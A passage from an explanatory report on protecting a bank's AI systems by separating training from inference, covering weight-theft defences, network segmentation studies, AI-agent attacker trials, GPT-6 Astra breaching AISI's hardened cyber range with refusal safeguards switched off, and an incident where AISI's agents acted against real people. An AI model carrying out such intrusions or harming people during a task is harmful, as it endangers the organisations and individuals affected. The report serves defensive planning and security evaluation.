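Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for a narrower threat, an attacker who can read the GPU's raw memory, or the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the machine, but doesn't control the server. On shared hardware, the attack could come from another customer's machine. Serving software normally stores the weights in long unbroken stretches, so an attacker can work out where each layer begins and ends. In a test on an ordinary server, the researchers copied the GPU's memory and rebuilt as much as 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours.

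Programs refer to GPU memory by virtual addresses, which the system translates into physical locations in 2 MB blocks called pages. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their pages across physical memory. The serving program still uses virtual addresses, so its calculations don't change. In the researchers' measurements, the share of the model stored in unbroken stretches of physical memory fell from over 90% to below 3%.

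With CloakLM running, the same attack couldn't rebuild even a 64 MB model in the time available. A model of that size takes up 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. A more sophisticated attacker might not have to try them all, for example if the numbers on two pages showed that they belonged together. Jain and colleagues expect attackers to adapt. The team also tested an attack that reads the traffic between the processor and the GPU, but simulated the listening device in software.

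CloakLM also fills the connection to the GPU with dummy traffic. This increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still short enough for theft to be practical.

The researchers measured no increase in the time the model took to answer. Scattering the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and repeating it every 1,500 processing steps had no noticeable effect on performance. The dummy traffic slows model loading. Jain and colleagues report a delay of about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but their measurements, such as 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights, work out to about 1.1 seconds per billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that is nearer 0.6 seconds per gigabyte. The bank's assistant would take about 80 to 150 seconds longer to start, depending on which figure is right.

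CloakLM does not protect against a server takeover, because an intruder who controls the serving program can read the weights through the same virtual addresses the program uses. It would add little if the bank runs the assistant on its own machines in its own building, and would be more useful on rented GPUs that share hardware with other customers' machines.

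## How well does separation hold up, and what does it cost?

No published study seems to have measured how a boundary between training and inference changes what an attacker can reach. The closest evidence comes from ordinary company networks, which researchers have mostly modeled or simulated.

### Divided networks under attack

*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) used data from a university and a life-care organization to model each network as a graph, with and without micro-segmentation, which gives each application its own small segment. Micro-segmentation improved the paper's measures of exposure and resistance to attack by 60–90%, and doubled the length of the path an attacker would have to follow to reach a target.

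The gain looks large because the researchers compared the divided networks with one in which every machine could connect to every other. Nobody attacked the networks, and one of the researchers works for a company that sells segmentation. *Simulation of Multi-Stage Attack and Defense Mechanisms in Smart Grids* (2024) describes a similar effect in a simulated power network, where firewalls between zones restricted the attacker's movement.

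Two newer studies used AI attackers. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks while another AI agent defended them. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

In each of the 10 runs on a network modeled on a technology company, the attacker took over between two and 12 machines. The other network, modeled on a healthcare provider and a government agency, had stricter divisions between its parts. In all 10 runs on that network, the defender held out or the run ended in a stalemate, although in one the attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended.

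Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' layout, but the comparison doesn't isolate the layout's effect. The company network had seven segments of its own, but it also had default passwords and passwords shared by several services. Better passwords might have protected some of those machines without changing the segments.

The paper also cites an earlier experiment on the same two networks with no defender. An AI attacker needed about four hours to take over the company network completely and about 48 hours to do the same to the stricter one.

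*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested where to put the defense in a simulated network of 30 machines, which held 30 pieces of data for the attacker to find. In an hour with no defender, the attacker found 20. Putting a defending agent on one machine made little difference. The attacker still found between 18 and 21, because most of the machines it attacked had near-identical neighbors. The bank's 20 assistant servers would have the same problem if engineers tightened the rules on only a few of them.

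When the defenders set default-deny rules on all 30 machines, the attacker found nothing. But the rules made every server unreachable, so they would also have shut out the company's own users. This result doesn't show how well an allow-list works when it lets a business keep running.

### A score for a whole network

These results are hard to compare because researchers measure segmentation in different ways. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, reviewed the research and found no agreed measure, while the main official frameworks rely on expert judgment. Dube proposes a simple score:

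segmentedness = 1 − (pairs of machines allowed to connect ÷ all possible pairs)

A security team can estimate this by testing random pairs. To get within 0.1 of the true score with 95% confidence, it needs

1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1² = 96.04, or 97 pairs after rounding up

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and 0.25 is the largest variance a yes-or-no result can have. The size of the network doesn't matter, so the method takes little work even for a very large company.

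Testing a sample of machine pairs is a weak way to prove that a boundary has no gaps. If all 97 tests find a blocked connection, Dube calculates that up to about 1.5% of pairs could still be open. In a network of 1,000 machines, which has 499,500 pairs, that is up to about 7,500 open pairs. The calculation also assumes beforehand that around 1% of pairs are open. Without that assumption, 97 blocked connections rule out only rates above about 3%.

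The bank has a narrower question and can answer it by testing every pair of machines across the boundary. If the bank has 20 assistant servers and 50 machines and data stores on the training side, there are 1,000 pairs to test. Each machine has 65,535 ports for TCP, the protocol most services use, so a scanner making 10,000 attempts a second could try every port for every pair in under two hours. The bank would still have to test separately for working credentials and for paths through a third machine.

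### Testing the boundary regularly

University Hospital Bonn tests its isolation automatically. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, describe a chat service that runs on one server in the hospital's data center and handles patient information without removing names. Its tests include the following:

- Containers try to contact public internet addresses, and every attempt has to fail.
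- The firewall rules have to match the expected list exactly, including the address and port of each permitted exception.
- Each container has to be on the right networks, and the server must expose only the expected ports.
- If a forbidden outside connection becomes possible, the containers have to shut down.

The system passed every test, and its monitoring detected no outside connections during a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists in July 2025. Nowak and colleagues don't report any attempt to break in, so the results show that the controls were working but not how well they would hold up against an intruder. The firewall runs on the same machine as the model, so someone who took full control of it could probably change the rules. The server also runs only inference, so it has no training side to protect.

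In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some cybersecurity tests it had believed were isolated were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration. An automatic check like the hospital's first one might have caught the mistake before the tests began.

The bank could run similar checks from its assistant's server, using the server's own credentials. The server should fail to read a transaction, connect to a training machine or look up an outside domain name. It should be able to fetch its model, because otherwise a broken server would pass every test. The bank should repeat the checks after each change to the network or a role, and at least daily in case someone made a change without telling the security team.

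With automatic shutdown, a security mistake causes an outage. The bank could accept an outage of its assistant, since customers can call a branch. Shutting down the fraud model would delay payments or let them through unchecked, so the bank would need a simpler set of fraud rules as a backup.

### Attackers with plenty of time

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, without human help. This result weakens the case for defenses meant mainly to slow an attacker down.

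According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and the models had to get administrator access to the research area. The table combines that article's figures with the run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
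|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Several conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms. One of Windows' protections for stored credentials was off, and the network was much smaller than a real company's.

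AISI intended the models to break in from outside, but an error in a router's settings let them connect to protected internal services from the start, though without a login. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI's review had missed the error. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target.

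Many defenses depend on an attacker running out of time or patience. A criminal might give up on a bank whose network takes weeks of tedious work to get through. At $168 a run, the same criminal could afford to have a model try dozens of companies. A median run started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish at about 9:30 on Saturday morning, before most of the bank's security staff returned. The bank therefore needs a way to cut off its serving segment at night, either automatically or through someone on duty.

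Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advises organizations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours instead of days. He expects models with comparable skills to be available with public weights during 2027. A criminal could run them without any company watching for misuse.

The result also weakens some of the older evidence for segmentation. In the *Synthetic APTs* study, the attacker that failed against the stricter network was an earlier model and had five and a half hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took almost three times as long, so an attacker's failure in a short test is weak evidence that a network is secure. A cap on outgoing traffic holds up better against more skillful attackers, because they still can't send a file out faster than the cap allows.

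Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh warning that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

The test doesn't show whether a model could cross a boundary with no path through it, because AISI's network had a path, which the router error made shorter, and the models found it. If the bank's assistant server has no route to the transaction store and no credential for it, an attacker needs another way in, such as a flaw in the firewall, log collector or release service, or control of an administrator's account. These are far fewer targets than a whole company network has.

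But AISI's reviewers also looked for paths and missed one, so the bank should assume its own graph may be missing an arrow. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation in its next version and test models from both outside and inside the network, which should give better evidence about boundaries.

### What separate hardware costs

The most obvious cost of separation is idle hardware. Suppose the assistant needs 20 machines for 10 busy hours each weekday and five machines the rest of the time. That comes to 1,590 machine-hours a week, but 20 machines provide 3,360, so the bank uses only 47% of what it pays for. The 1,770 idle hours are more than its eight training machines provide in a week of running nonstop.

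The Bonn service is a small-scale example of this. It needed eight GPUs to run a model with 671 billion weights, though its busiest hour in the pilot brought just 40 requests, never more than two at once. Even with less traffic, it would have needed all eight GPUs to run the same model.

Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, give one of the few direct estimates of what dedicated hardware costs. They compared a commercial model service with their company's own GPUs for one developer's coding work over two 28-day periods. The company's GPUs cost 40.1% less than the commercial service if other users shared them, but 43.8% more if the company reserved them, so reserved hardware cost about 2.4 times as much as shared hardware. The estimate covers only one developer, and the sharing was between users of the same kind of service, so the figure for training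 and inference could be quite different.

Separation adds little to storage costs. Keeping the assistant's 140 GB model file in both the staging area and the model store adds about $3 a month at two cents per gigabyte. The offline feature store and the transactions stay on the training side, so the bank doesn't need a second copy of its largest datasets.

Staff time probably costs more, though no study seems to have measured it. Someone has to maintain two sets of accounts, keys and firewall rules, and investigate when a test fails. The Bonn hospital also had to get approval from its board, data protection officer, information security officer, compliance department and works council. The security officer required a live audit, and staff had to complete a training course before logging in.

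Adding controls to an existing system can halt work. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI paused internal projects involving Astra that didn't meet its new requirements for isolated testing, network restrictions and protection of the weights. AISI stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its agents acted against real people in an incident it reported in August 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluations could resume, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. These organizations were containing unusually capable models, so the bank's delays should be shorter, but building the boundary before launching the assistant would still be less disruptive.

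### Lending machines between the two sides

An organization can recover some of the idle hours by lending inference servers to training jobs. Aryl, a scheduler described in 2022, does this and takes the servers back when requests increase. If the bank lent 15 of its assistant's machines every night and weekend, it could in theory more than double its training capacity.

Switching a machine between inference and training takes little time compared with the hours the bank would gain. If erasing, reinstalling and restarting took an hour per machine for each loan, five loans of 15 machines would use 75 of the 1,770 idle machine-hours. Training jobs would also have to save checkpoints often, because the bank would take the machines back every weekday morning.

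The security risk is more serious. An intruder who took over an assistant server in the afternoon could still be on it in the evening, when the bank connected it to the training network and gave it the support records. Lending the server would then give the intruder the access that separation is meant to prevent, so the bank has to make sure that nothing from the server's earlier use survives the move.

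| What could remain on the machine | Why it matters | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder's programs | They would run next to the training data | Erase the machine and reinstall it from a signed image, using a system that the machine can't control |
| Altered firmware in a GPU or network card | It can survive reinstallation | Compare the firmware with known good versions |
| Customer conversations or training records | Either side could read the other's data | Encrypt the disks with a new key for each loan, destroy the old key, and clear the GPU memory |
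| Credentials from the earlier role | They may work for some hours | Cancel them, and have the storage reject them from the wrong network |
| Old network connections | The machine could be on both sides at once | Change the connections at the switch or in the cloud provider's settings, then test that the old routes fail |

Firmware is the hardest of these to check, because an infected component might return false results when inspected. A bank that can't verify the firmware could lend machines only for work that involves no sensitive data, such as testing models on public questions. It could also erase old training machines and reuse them as model servers, as long as they never go back to training.

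Lending also conflicts with another protection, which is to keep training and serving machines on separate RDMA networks with no cable between them. If the bank does this, a borrowed machine can't join a large training job at full speed. It could still train a model that fits on one machine, as the fraud model probably does.

If the bank rents its hardware by the hour, it can more simply return the assistant's spare machines to the cloud provider each evening and rent different ones for training, leaving the provider to clean them between customers. This works only while the provider has machines available, and a bank that signed a long contract for a lower price would still pay for the idle ones.
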